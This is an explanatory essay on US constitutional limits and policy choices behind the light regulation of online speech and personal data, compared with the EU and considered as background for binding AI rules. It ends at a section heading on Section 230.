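# Why the United States left online speech and data largely unregulated, and what that means for binding AI rules

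## The constitutional rules and the gaps in US internet law

The United States regulates online speech and personal data more lightly than most other wealthy democracies. Congress has never passed a general law on online content or on what companies may do with the data they collect about people. The European Union has both kinds of law, and in 2024 it adopted a general law on artificial intelligence. American lawmakers now face a similar choice over AI. They can extend the light-touch regulation of websites to AI, relying mainly on markets, self-regulation and action after harm has happened, or they can write binding rules, meaning legal duties backed by penalties.

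Fraud and defamation are unlawful on a website just as they are in a newspaper, federal statutes protect medical files and credit reports, and at least 19 states have general privacy laws. Commentators often say that the United States "declined to regulate" the internet, but that is not literally true. Congress declined to pass a general statute, and constitutional rules help explain the uneven coverage that resulted.

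### Rights against the government

Most rights in the US Constitution are negative rights, which forbid the government from doing certain things to people. The First Amendment bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. The Constitution contains very few positive rights, which oblige the government to provide something, such as a law that protects one private person from another.

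The Constitution's rights also do not bind private companies, with rare exceptions such as the ban on slavery. Lawyers call this the state action principle. A social media company that deletes a post does not violate the First Amendment, because the company is not the government. Constitutional privacy rights likewise generally guard only against government intrusion, according to *Data Protection Law*, a 2019 overview by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff who advise Congress. The Supreme Court has suggested since 1977 that people may have a right to keep personal information from disclosure, but it has rejected the claim in every case that raised it.

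In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get the record of a person's movements from a phone company. The ruling did not stop the company from selling the same record. A statute, the Communications Act, limited the company by requiring carriers to get a customer's consent before sharing certain data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the act, fined AT&T more than $57 million and Verizon nearly $47 million over location data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the agency accused the carriers of selling the data to middlemen. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the FCC may issue orders imposing such fines without a jury, partly because the orders do not settle the dispute and the carriers need not pay at once, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on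 FCC Fines* (2026).

In the EU, by contrast, Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data. It requires fair processing on a legal basis and an independent authority to check compliance. The Charter, too, is addressed mainly to public bodies, but they must ensure that the law protects this right, including against companies.

Many scholars conclude that European technology law is driven by rights and American law by markets. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) dispute the European half of this account, arguing that EU lawmakers use the language of rights to justify rules whose real purpose is to manage risk and keep a union of many states stable. They may be right about motives, but abolishing data protection would still conflict with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, while the US Constitution does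 not require Congress to regulate personal data.

Congress also has the power to act, because the Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce and the Supreme Court treated personal information as an article of commerce in *Reno v. Condon* (2000). So the missing right cannot by itself explain why Congress has not passed a statute. The First Amendment is the harder constitutional limit, because courts can use it to strike down a law that Congress or a state has passed.

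### How courts test a law on speech

Imagine a website where people write about dieting, and a state that worries about teenagers who starve themselves. The state passes an invented law, the Fasting Act, with five rules for the site:

- No post may encourage anyone to fast for more than three days.
- Videos may not start playing with sound on their own at night.
- No advertisement may promote fasting pills.
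- Every page must carry a warning that fasting is dangerous.
- A new article about fasting needs the approval of the state health board before it goes online.

A court would first ask whether a rule concerns speech at all. If the state only applied its fire code to the building that houses the site's servers, the First Amendment would hardly be relevant. All five rules of the Fasting Act concern speech, but a court would not apply the same test to all of them.

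**Content-based laws and strict scrutiny.** The ban on encouraging long fasts is a content-based law because it applies to a post based on what the post says. Content-based laws can be hard to distinguish from other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) contrasts two Supreme Court cases about street signs. In one, a town's law was content-based because it treated "political" signs more strictly than "ideological" ones. In the other, a city had stricter rules for signs advertising something located elsewhere. That law was not content-based because it depended on location, even though an inspector had to read the sign to apply it.

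Courts test most content-based laws by strict scrutiny, which governments rarely pass. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so. Protecting the health of minors can count as a compelling interest, but the state would need evidence that the posts it restricts do real harm. It would also lose if a milder measure, perhaps a filter that parents can switch on, would work.

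Another problem with the Fasting Act is that it silences only those who argue for fasting, while leaving people free to argue against it. Courts call this viewpoint discrimination and treat it as the worst kind of content-based law. The newest case on this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado let licensed counselors support a minor's gender transition but forbade them to help a minor try to change sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the ban. Colorado answered that it was regulating treatment and that any effect on speech was incidental. The Court disagreed 8–1 because speaking was all Chiles did. According to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, the justices sent the case back to the lower courts for strict scrutiny instead of striking down the ban themselves, but strongly hinted that it would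 fail. By this reasoning, a state could not save its ban on fasting posts by calling the posts a health service.

**Intermediate scrutiny.** The rule about night-time sound is content-neutral because it applies to every video, whatever its subject. It therefore faces intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, the government must have an important interest, the rule may not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires, and the site must still have other good ways to reach its audience. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), laws are more likely to survive this test than strict scrutiny, but it is still a high bar. The Supreme Court used this test in 1989 to uphold a rule on the volume of music at a park bandshell.

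The government can also regulate what computer code does. In 2022 a federal appeals court assumed that writing code is protected speech but upheld a ban on distributing tools that break copy protection, because the ban was aimed at what the code does and not at any message in it.

**Commercial speech.** An advertisement for fasting pills is commercial speech, meaning speech tied to selling a product, and it gets less protection than a political essay or a novel. A restriction on truthful advertising for a lawful product must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary, though courts require only a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose. The state may ban a misleading advertisement, such as one promising that the pills make a month without food safe.

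**Compelled speech.** Requiring the warning forces the site to say something, which the First Amendment also limits. Courts usually treat a law that compels speech as content-based, since it changes what the speaker says. The 1985 case *Zauderer* created an important exception for sellers. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the seller's own product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to a proper aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. A caffeine notice in the pill advertisement would probably qualify. A warning on every user's essay is much less likely to qualify, because the essays are not advertisements and some of the writers would dispute the warning. Courts disagree over whether *Zauderer* applies outside advertising.

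The approval rule is a prior restraint because the government steps in before publication, whereas an ordinary penalty comes afterwards and follows a hearing. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints. They trace the First Amendment to the licensing laws of 16th- and 17th-century England, under which officials decided what could be printed and by whom. Courts presume heavily against a prior restraint but do not automatically strike it down. They may demand safeguards, such as requiring the health board to go promptly to a judge and prove its case. Licensing a business for health or safety reasons, without regard to what it publishes, raises less concern.

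**Facial challenges.** The website can sue before it is fined. It can bring a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down the law in general, or an as-applied challenge, which concerns only the site's own posts. It can also ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks the law while the case continues.

A facial challenge is harder to win. Outside speech cases, the challenger must normally show that a law is invalid in all its applications or has no plainly legitimate use. In speech cases, the challenger need only show overbreadth, meaning that the law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may properly forbid. In 2010 the Supreme Court used this argument to strike down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty, because the ban could also cover hunting videos. In 2023 it rejected the same argument against a law on encouraging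 illegal immigration, after reading that law narrowly. If the website loses its facial challenge, it or another site may still win a later case on particular facts.

### What federal law does cover

The main categories of speech that fall outside these protections are fraud, defamation, obscenity, child sexual abuse material, true threats, incitement to imminent violence, "fighting words" and speech that forms part of a crime. These categories are narrow and have long histories, and the Supreme Court resists adding to them. In *Chiles*, it refused to recognize a new one for substandard professional care. Much speech that other democracies restrict therefore remains lawful in the United States, including Nazi imagery and most false statements about politics.

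The oldest US protection for personal data is judge-made state law. It grew out of an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, and most states now let people sue over intrusion into their private lives or publication of private facts. These lawsuits work better against a prying newspaper than against a company that quietly compiles purchase records.

Congress began with the government's own records on individuals. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies use and disclose these records and lets people see and correct them. For private business, Congress has passed sectoral privacy laws, each covering only one industry or one kind of data. The table lists the main ones, most of which appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) or the 2019 overview.

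| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | Can individuals sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act (1934; telephone privacy rules added in 1996) | Telephone, cable and satellite companies | Get consent before sharing certain customer data | Yes |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) | Credit bureaus, the firms that supply them and the users of their reports | Keep reports accurate and use them only for permitted purposes | Yes |
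| Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (1974) | Schools and colleges with federal funding | Get consent before releasing student records | No |
| Stored Communications Act (1986) | Providers that store electronic messages | Do not disclose them without authorization | Yes |
| Video Privacy Protection Act (1988) | Video rental and streaming services | Get consent before revealing what a customer watched | Yes |
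| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (1996) | Health care providers, health plans, clearinghouses and their contractors | Get the patient's consent before sharing records, with exceptions such as treatment and payment | No |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) | Websites aimed at children under 13, or that knowingly collect their data | Get a parent's consent | No |
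| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999) | Financial institutions | Let customers opt out before sharing data with outside firms | No |

Protection depends on who holds the data, and the results can look arbitrary. A streaming service needs a customer's consent to reveal which films they watched, but no similar federal law protects the list of articles someone read on a news site. A hospital must keep a diagnosis confidential, but a fitness app that infers the same condition usually falls outside the health privacy law. The Congressional Research Service points out that data brokers, which compile and sell information on people they have no dealings with, have no federal privacy statute of their own. The credit-reporting law covers some of them, and a 2024 law bars them from selling sensitive data to foreign adversaries.

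The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency that Congress created in 1914, partly fills this gap. It enforces a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company deceives customers if, for instance, it breaks the promises in its own privacy policy. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency has built something like a general set of privacy norms through many individual cases. But a company that plainly discloses that it sells everything it collects has not deceived anyone, and the agency usually cannot seek a fine for a first violation of the general ban.

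The agency is also less independent than it was. On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's firing of an FTC commissioner without cause. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes the 6–3 ruling as the end of a precedent that had stood for 91 years. The ban on unfair and deceptive practices is unchanged, but how hard the agency enforces it now depends more directly on the president.

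### What the European Union has in addition

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies to almost every organization that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the organization is based. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Congress has passed no comparable law. The latest attempt, the SECURE Data Act, went to committee in April 2026 and was still there at the end of August, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB8413* (2026).

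The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to act on notices of illegal content and to explain removals to users. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. US federal law has takedown duties for copyright infringement and for intimate images posted without consent, but no general equivalent of the EU act. Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

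The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. It also sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and its requirements phase in over several years. The United States has no general AI statute, so AI companies there are subject to older federal laws, such as the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and to any laws the states enact.

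There are three competing explanations for why Congress left these gaps. The first is that the First Amendment blocked the laws that Europe was free to pass. The second is that the gaps were deliberate policy, because both parties decided in the 1990s that markets would govern the internet better than regulators. The third is that Congress could have passed general laws, and at times wanted to, but failed mainly because of lobbying and deadlock.

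## The view that the Constitution stood in the way

According to this view, Congress tried to regulate the internet and the courts stopped it. In February 1996, Congress made it a crime to show children indecent material on the internet. The Supreme Court struck down most of that law sixteen months later. Congress then wrote a narrower law, which never took effect. In later cases, the Court protected lies about military honors and the sale of data on what doctors prescribe. Given these rulings, the argument goes, no sensible legislator would draft a general law on online content or personal data, because the courts would strike it down.

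This argument could hold even if courts struck down few statutes, because members of Congress who expect to lose in court may never write the bill. Unwritten bills leave no record, so the view is hard to confirm or refute. It is easier to check how much the rulings prohibited and whether they came early enough to explain the gaps in regulation.

### The indecency laws

In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Supreme Court considered two provisions of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. One made it a crime to knowingly send an "obscene or indecent" message to anyone under 18. The other made it a crime to send a minor "patently offensive" depictions of sex or excretion, or to display them where a minor could see them. Violations carried up to two years in prison. Speakers had a defense if they took effective steps to keep minors out or required a credit card or an adult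 identification number.

The government's best hope was the law of broadcasting. In 1978 the Court had upheld an order against a radio station for airing a monologue called "Filthy Words" on an afternoon when children were in the audience. If websites were like radio stations, Congress could police indecency on them too. Justice John Paul Stevens, who had written the main opinion in that case, rejected the comparison. The government had supervised radio for decades, there were not enough frequencies for everyone who wanted one, and a broadcast can take a listener by surprise. But in 1997 no agency supervised the internet, anyone with a phone line could publish, and the trial court had found that users seldom came across sexual material by accident. Stevens saw "no basis for qualifying the level of First Amendment scrutiny" online.

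This was probably the most important step in the case. It gave websites the same protection as newspapers and removed the one established theory under which Congress could have restricted lawful but indecent content across a whole medium.

The Court struck down the act's limits on indecent speech, mainly because they also restricted what adults could say to each other. Someone writing to a chat room of 100 people had to assume that at least one was a minor and write accordingly. The trial court had found no effective way to check ages in e-mail, newsgroups or chat rooms, and age checks on websites cost more than most noncommercial publishers could pay. It had also found that software that let parents filter what their children saw would soon be widely available. The act also left "indecent" undefined. Stevens pointed out that a father who e-mailed birth-control information to his 17-year-old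 at college could go to prison if people in the college town found it offensive. All nine justices agreed that the act was at least partly unconstitutional. The ban on sending minors obscene material survived, as did Section 230, a part of the act that nobody had challenged.

*Reno* left Congress more room to regulate than its reputation suggests. The drafters had rejected amendments that would have confined the act to material harmful to minors, or to material without redeeming value. Congress had held no hearings on the special problems the act raised, and the Justice Department had told a senator that existing laws on obscenity and child pornography were enough. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for herself and Chief Justice William Rehnquist, described the act as an attempt to create "adult zones" on the internet and thought such zones could be constitutional. Her main objection was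 that most websites in 1997 had no reliable way to check a visitor's age, a technological limit that has since changed.

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which fixed most of what the Court had objected to. The new law applied only to commercial websites and only to material "harmful to minors", a term it defined much as courts define obscenity, with an exception for work of serious value to minors. A site that asked for a credit card or other proof of age had a defense. A federal judge in Philadelphia still blocked the law before anyone could enforce it, and the case went to the Supreme Court twice. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) the justices voted 5–4 to keep the law on hold, because filters might well work better. A filter on a home computer also blocks foreign sites and does not make adults identify themselves to read lawful material. After a trial, the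 lower courts struck the law down, and in January 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

The 1998 act is the best evidence for the constitutional explanation. Congress followed the Court's directions fairly closely and the government defended the act for ten years, yet nobody ever enforced it. But in 2003 the Supreme Court upheld a law that makes public libraries install filters if they want federal help paying for internet access. Both of the failed acts were also about sex. Congress never passed a general law on illegal or harmful content like those in Europe, so the courts never ruled on one.

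### False statements

A law against online falsehoods would also have been vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, judging by *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, though he had never served in the military. The Stolen Valor Act made it a crime to lie about military decorations, and the government defended the act by arguing that false statements have no value and therefore no constitutional protection.

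The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, explained that laws on fraud, perjury and defamation punish lies tied to some further harm. He said the Act had no such limit, and that upholding it would let the government list subjects on which lying is a crime. Kennedy also thought that a public database of medal winners would expose liars without the need to prosecute anyone.

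So a general American ban on misinformation would almost certainly fail, though a narrower law might survive. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, whose votes Kennedy needed for a majority, applied something like intermediate scrutiny and suggested that Congress could try again with a more limited statute. Congress did so in 2013, making it a crime to lie about certain medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

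*Alvarez* may help explain why Congress has not banned false posts about vaccines or elections, but the Supreme Court decided the case in 2012, so it can hardly explain decisions Congress made in the 1990s.

### Whether selling data is speech

The leading case on personal data is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies must by law record the drug, the dose and the doctor's name for each prescription they fill. Federal health privacy law forbids them to sell data that identifies patients. Many therefore remove the patients' names and sell the rest to companies such as IMS Health, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Vermont Prescription Data Mining Law* explains. These companies work out what each doctor prescribes and supply reports to drug manufacturers. Before visiting a doctor, a sales representative can read the report to learn which drugs the doctor favors and which arguments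 might work. The industry calls these visits detailing.

Vermont wanted to protect medical privacy and to make detailing, the practice of sending sales representatives to promote drugs to doctors, harder. Its law said that without a doctor's consent, pharmacies could not sell data that identified the doctor or disclose it for marketing, and manufacturers could not use it for marketing, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011). But the state let medical researchers use similar information. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University notes that the state also used such information in its own program for educating doctors about drugs.

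Gibson Dunn (2011) recounts that the trial judge upheld Vermont's law as an ordinary regulation of commercial speech, because it affected the data only in marketing. The appeals court covering Vermont struck the law down, although the one covering New Hampshire had upheld a similar statute there.

The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law 6–3. Kennedy, again writing the main opinion, first addressed whom the law singled out. A state educator could study a doctor's prescribing record and then visit the doctor to recommend generic drugs, but a company's representative could not use the same record to argue for the brand-name version. Kennedy therefore concluded that the burden was "based on the content of speech and the identity of the speaker", as quoted by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

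Because the Court found such a burden, it held Vermont to at least the test for commercial speech, and the law failed it. Privacy could not justify the law, since so many people other than marketers could still get the data. Saving money on health care could not justify it either. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Vermont Prescriber Data-Restriction Law* notes that the Court thought the law served this goal only indirectly. Vermont hoped to cut costs by making one side's arguments less persuasive, which the First Amendment generally does not allow.

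Kennedy also wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". If courts took that sentence literally, every privacy statute would be a restriction on speech. But Kennedy reasoned that Vermont would lose even if the data were a mere commodity, because the state had singled out one group of speakers. He added that a law allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, as the federal health privacy law does, would have been a different case. Courts usually prefer narrow restrictions on speech, but after *Sorrell* a broad privacy law may be safer than a narrow one, because a state that denies data to only one kind of buyer appears to object to what that buyer will say.

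The idea that privacy law restricts speech is older than *Sorrell*. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, made the case in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000). For example, a grocer might lawfully learn that a customer buys ten packs of cigarettes a week and tell an insurance company. Volokh argued that a law against sharing this true information gives the customer a right to stop other people from speaking about them, which courts would not normally allow if the speaker were a neighbor or a reporter. He accepted one large exception, that the government may enforce the grocer's promise of confidentiality, even an implied one. But he warned that the government could also censor biographies and news reports using the other popular justifications, such as that facts about people are their property or that the public has no legitimate interest in them.

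Jane Bambauer, also a law professor, extended the argument from sharing data to collecting it in *Is Data Speech?* (2014). She argued that the First Amendment should protect creating knowledge as well as expressing it, because people need facts before they can form opinions. Some privacy laws could still be valid under her view, but the government would have to justify itself in court when it stops someone from recording or analyzing a fact because of what they might learn from it.

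Neil Richards replied in *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015) that most data rules are ordinary commercial regulation. Businesses exchange information in almost everything they do, including fixing prices, hiring people and selling shares, yet nobody thinks that antitrust, employment or securities law must therefore pass strict scrutiny. If selling a database is protected speech just because a database contains information, much of the regulation of a modern economy becomes suspect. Breyer had objected similarly in his *Sorrell* dissent. Richards reads *Sorrell* as a case about a state taking sides in a debate. He agrees that rules stopping the press from publishing true facts are a different matter, which is why his title includes "mostly".

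The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Neither would let the government punish a newspaper for an accurate story about a senator's health, and neither objects to making a bank keep a promise of confidentiality. They disagree about whether the government may stop a grocer from sharing customers' information when the grocer never promised to keep it confidential.

Judges have mostly reached Richards's results without adopting his theory. They tend to assume that a sale of data is speech of some kind, apply intermediate scrutiny or something close to it, and uphold the law:

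- In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Fair Credit Reporting Act when Trans Union, a credit bureau, claimed a right to sell marketing lists drawn from its credit files. A year later it upheld privacy rules under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act as well.
- In 2009 the same court upheld an FCC rule that telephone companies must get a customer's consent before sharing calling records with outside marketing partners. The FCC had lost a similar case in Denver in 1999, because it had not shown that letting customers opt out would be inadequate.
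- In 2016, after *Sorrell*, a federal judge in New York rejected a First Amendment attack on a Michigan law that kept magazine publishers from disclosing who their subscribers were.

The federal laws on health records and children's data also remain in force, decades after Congress passed them.

The constitutional explanation is therefore weak for data. Congress passed no general privacy law in the fifteen years before *Sorrell*, when companies had less reason to expect to win such a case, and many states have passed one since. The First Amendment does affect how legislators should write these laws. Singling out one industry is risky, and a rule requiring advance consent is harder to defend than a right to opt out. These are reasons to draft carefully, but they do not explain why Congress passed no general law.

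### What the courts have allowed since 2024

In the past few years, state legislatures have tested the constitutional limits much more often than Congress has. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, TikTok and X, is a party to many of the resulting cases.

**Moody v. NetChoice (2024).** Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from suppressing posts and users they disliked. Florida forbade them to ban political candidates, among other things, and Texas forbade them to remove posts because of the viewpoint expressed. NetChoice challenged both laws on their face. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had looked mainly at services like Facebook's news feed, though the laws might also cover direct messages, e-mail or payment apps. Justice Kagan's opinion required a court to work out everything a law covers, decide which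 applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the rest before finding the law overbroad.

On the substance, *Moody* helped the platforms. Kagan wrote that a company choosing and ranking posts for a feed is acting as an editor, and that Texas may not interfere just to get a better balance of opinions. She added that the Texas law, as applied to such feeds, would fail even intermediate scrutiny. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a concurrence whether the same reasoning holds when AI does the choosing.

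But winning now takes much longer. The Florida case is still before the trial judge who first blocked the law in 2021. Masnick and Gellis, of the technology blog Techdirt, report that in June 2026 the judge found the law "literally impossible" to obey but still sent the case to trial.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a 2024 law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold the app's American business. The law threatened a great deal of speech, since TikTok had 170 million American users. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because Congress's reason for the law, keeping China's government from collecting Americans' data, was unrelated to what people posted. The Vermont law in *Sorrell* also limited the use of data, but it targeted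 a particular kind of persuasion. The Court stressed that its TikTok ruling was narrow and relied on the app's scale and its exposure to a foreign adversary, so the ruling does not establish that Congress could shut down an American platform in the same way.

**Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025).** Texas requires a website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. Congress tried something similar in 1998, and by the reasoning of the 2004 decision the Texas law should have faced strict scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had voted to keep the 1998 law on hold, wrote the 6–3 decision upholding the Texas law. He reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, so a state may ask for proof of age, and that adults have no right to avoid being asked. Because the law affects adults only incidentally, he concluded,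 intermediate scrutiny is enough. He distinguished *Reno* and the 2004 case as concerning outright bans, and noted how much the internet had changed since then. Kagan, dissenting, wanted to keep strict scrutiny but thought the Texas law might well pass it.

This decision weakens the constitutional explanation more than any other. If Congress passed an age-verification law for pornography sites today, it would probably stand. The constitutional barrier to that kind of law was real, but it ended after about 28 years.

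### From pornography to social media

The harder question is whether the same reasoning covers sites where most of the material is lawful for children to see. Mississippi requires social media sites to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent for those under 18. WRVO's *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect* (2025) calls this law "far broader" than the one on pornography. NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to block it while the case continued, and the justices refused in August 2025. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional under existing precedents but that NetChoice had not met the high standard for emergency relief, according to Particle.news' *Supreme Court Lets Mississippi Enforce Social Media Age-Verification Law*. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the Court would finally rule.

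The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has judged California's laws provision by provision. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided in September 2025, it considered a law against "addictive feeds", which stops platforms from showing minors a feed personalized from their past behavior unless a parent agrees. The court let most of the law stand for the time being. NetChoice could not show that the feed rule was invalid as a whole, because some feeds may express a company's editorial judgment while others may only react to what a user clicks. But the court blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide the number of "likes" on a post from minors by default, because that rule was content-based and failed strict scrutiny.

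The second *Bonta* ruling, in March 2026, concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a broader law on services that children are likely to use. A trial judge had blocked all of it. The Ninth Circuit lifted much of that order because NetChoice had not made the comparison that *Moody* requires. It left certain limits on manipulative design and the use of children's data blocked because their wording was too vague for companies to know what they had to do. The state could fix that problem with clearer wording, which would not help if the court had found that the state may not regulate the subject at all.

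Ohio won a bigger victory in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), though the decision is less clear than the result. Ohio requires social media sites that are likely to attract children to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 can open an account. Fines for ignoring the law can rise to $10,000 a day. A trial judge struck it down in 2025, and in June 2026 the appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one. The three judges took three different positions:

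- Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny. The law exempts sites where users only comment on news stories or review products, and it lists subject matter among the signs that a site attracts children, so it is content-based. Clay nevertheless found that it passed, because the harm comes from children using social media unsupervised and parental consent addresses exactly that.
- Judge Alice Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny should apply but did not decide. For her it was enough that NetChoice had not met its burden under *Moody*. (The two sides had agreed to skip discovery, the stage at which each can demand evidence from the other.)
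- Judge Kevin Ritz, dissenting, also applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the law failed.

Only Clay held that Ohio's law survives strict scrutiny, and his reasoning is open to attack. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. Clay thought Ohio's evidence was stronger and relied heavily on the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory about social media and young people, but he conceded that much of the evidence shows only correlation. Batchelder quoted a similar admission from the advisory, although she also cited a natural experiment: as Facebook spread from one college to the next, depression among students rose 9% from its earlier level and anxiety 12%. College students are older than the children the Ohio law protects,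 however, and a judge who reads *Brown* strictly would want more evidence of harm.

Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, calls the ruling an unusual setback for NetChoice. That seems right, since Clay's opinion quotes a Georgia judge who observed in 2025 that courts had blocked nearly all the similar state laws NetChoice had challenged.

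Texas has gone further than Ohio by regulating app stores instead of individual sites. Its 2025 law makes them verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys anything inside one. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The Fifth Circuit's *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (June 2026) let it take effect while the case continues. The order treats an app listing as, at most, commercial speech, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. Texas then needs only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its purpose, and the majority thought it probably had one. The third judge agreed with the outcome but didn't join this reasoning.

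The commercial-speech argument could considerably loosen the constitutional limits on state regulation if other courts accept it. Most online services ask users to agree to a contract and collect data from them, so a state could describe many restrictions on access as rules about a transaction. The challengers object that the Texas law also limits access to news and educational material, which the First Amendment fully protects. The Supreme Court declined to block the law on July 6 in one-sentence orders, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court won’t block Texas from enforcing law requiring age verification* (2026).

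### How far the limits have loosened

The Constitution's substantive limits on regulating speech have loosened mainly for laws that protect children or national security. Elsewhere they look about as strong as before. *Moody* extended full First Amendment protection to the way platforms edit their feeds. *Chiles*, the talk-therapy case, shows that protecting children does not justify a law that favors one viewpoint. These rulings do not suggest that Congress could now ban false posts or order platforms to remove lawful speech that adults want to read.

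Some critics expect the exception for children to spread. Masnick and Gellis warned in 2025 that the pornography ruling would extend beyond pornography, and they regard the Ohio decision as proof. A site cannot find out which users are children without checking everyone, so a rule for minors also subjects adults to age checks. The Court struck down the law in *Reno* partly because of that burden on adults, but in *Free Speech Coalition* it treated the burden as incidental.

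Procedural rulings have changed how every kind of law can be challenged. After *Moody*, a trade association needs evidence about many services to get a statute struck down in one suit. Both judges in the Ohio majority also held that NetChoice could not assert the free-speech rights of its members' young users. Clay reasoned that companies that profit from children's attention may not want what is best for the children. And since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal judge who blocks a law can generally protect only the parties who sued, so a victory for NetChoice's members may not protect other companies. A legislature can now expect a constitutionally doubtful law to stay in force longer, at least against some companies, than it could when the courts blocked the 1998 act for a decade.

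In October 2026 NetChoice previewed a petition asking the Supreme Court to review the Ohio decision, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). NetChoice argued that the law "restricts access to massive quantities of constitutionally protected speech". The Court's orders on Mississippi and Texas let those states enforce their laws for now, but left open whether a state may require a parent's permission before a teenager uses ordinary social media.

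## The view that Washington chose to leave the internet to the market

According to this view, Congress and the White House had other options and turned them down. In the mid-1990s, leaders of both parties came to believe that the internet would grow fastest if the government mostly left it alone. They wrote that belief into Section 230, a statute, and the 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a presidential policy paper. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on online indecency in those years, but no court ordered Congress to protect websites from defamation suits or told the president to prefer self-regulation to a privacy law.

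Officials rejected rules that courts would probably have upheld and gave economic reasons for doing so, which is what we would expect if the view is right. However, some of the documents that give those reasons also mention constitutional concerns.

### Two lawsuits about online defamation

Under American defamation law, a newspaper is liable as a publisher for a libel it prints, because it chooses what to print. A newsstand is a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. In the early 1990s judges had to decide which of the two an online service resembled.

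CompuServe, an early online service, carried a daily newsletter about the news business called Rumorville. An outside firm wrote and uploaded it, and CompuServe had no chance to read it first. A competitor of Rumorville sued CompuServe over statements in the newsletter. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared CompuServe to a newsstand or a library and ruled in its favor because it had not known about the statements.

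Its rival Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families. It had content guidelines, software that screened out offensive words, and discussion leaders who could delete posts. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on one of its boards that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage on Long Island, had committed fraud in a share offering. The brokerage sued. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge ruled that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by policing its boards. (Two of the brokerage's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

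Under the two rulings, a service that deleted some libelous posts risked liability for any it missed, so services were safer ignoring what their users posted. The Prodigy decision came from a state trial court and did not bind other judges, but it alarmed two members of the House, Republican Christopher Cox and Democrat Ron Wyden. They wanted companies to be able to remove offensive material without becoming liable as publishers. The House adopted their proposal 420–4 in August 1995, and it became Section 230.

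The Senate had already passed its ban on online indecency. Cox and Wyden offered their proposal as an alternative that relied on companies and parents instead of prosecutors. Congress enacted both in February 1996.

### The text of Section 230 and its first major test

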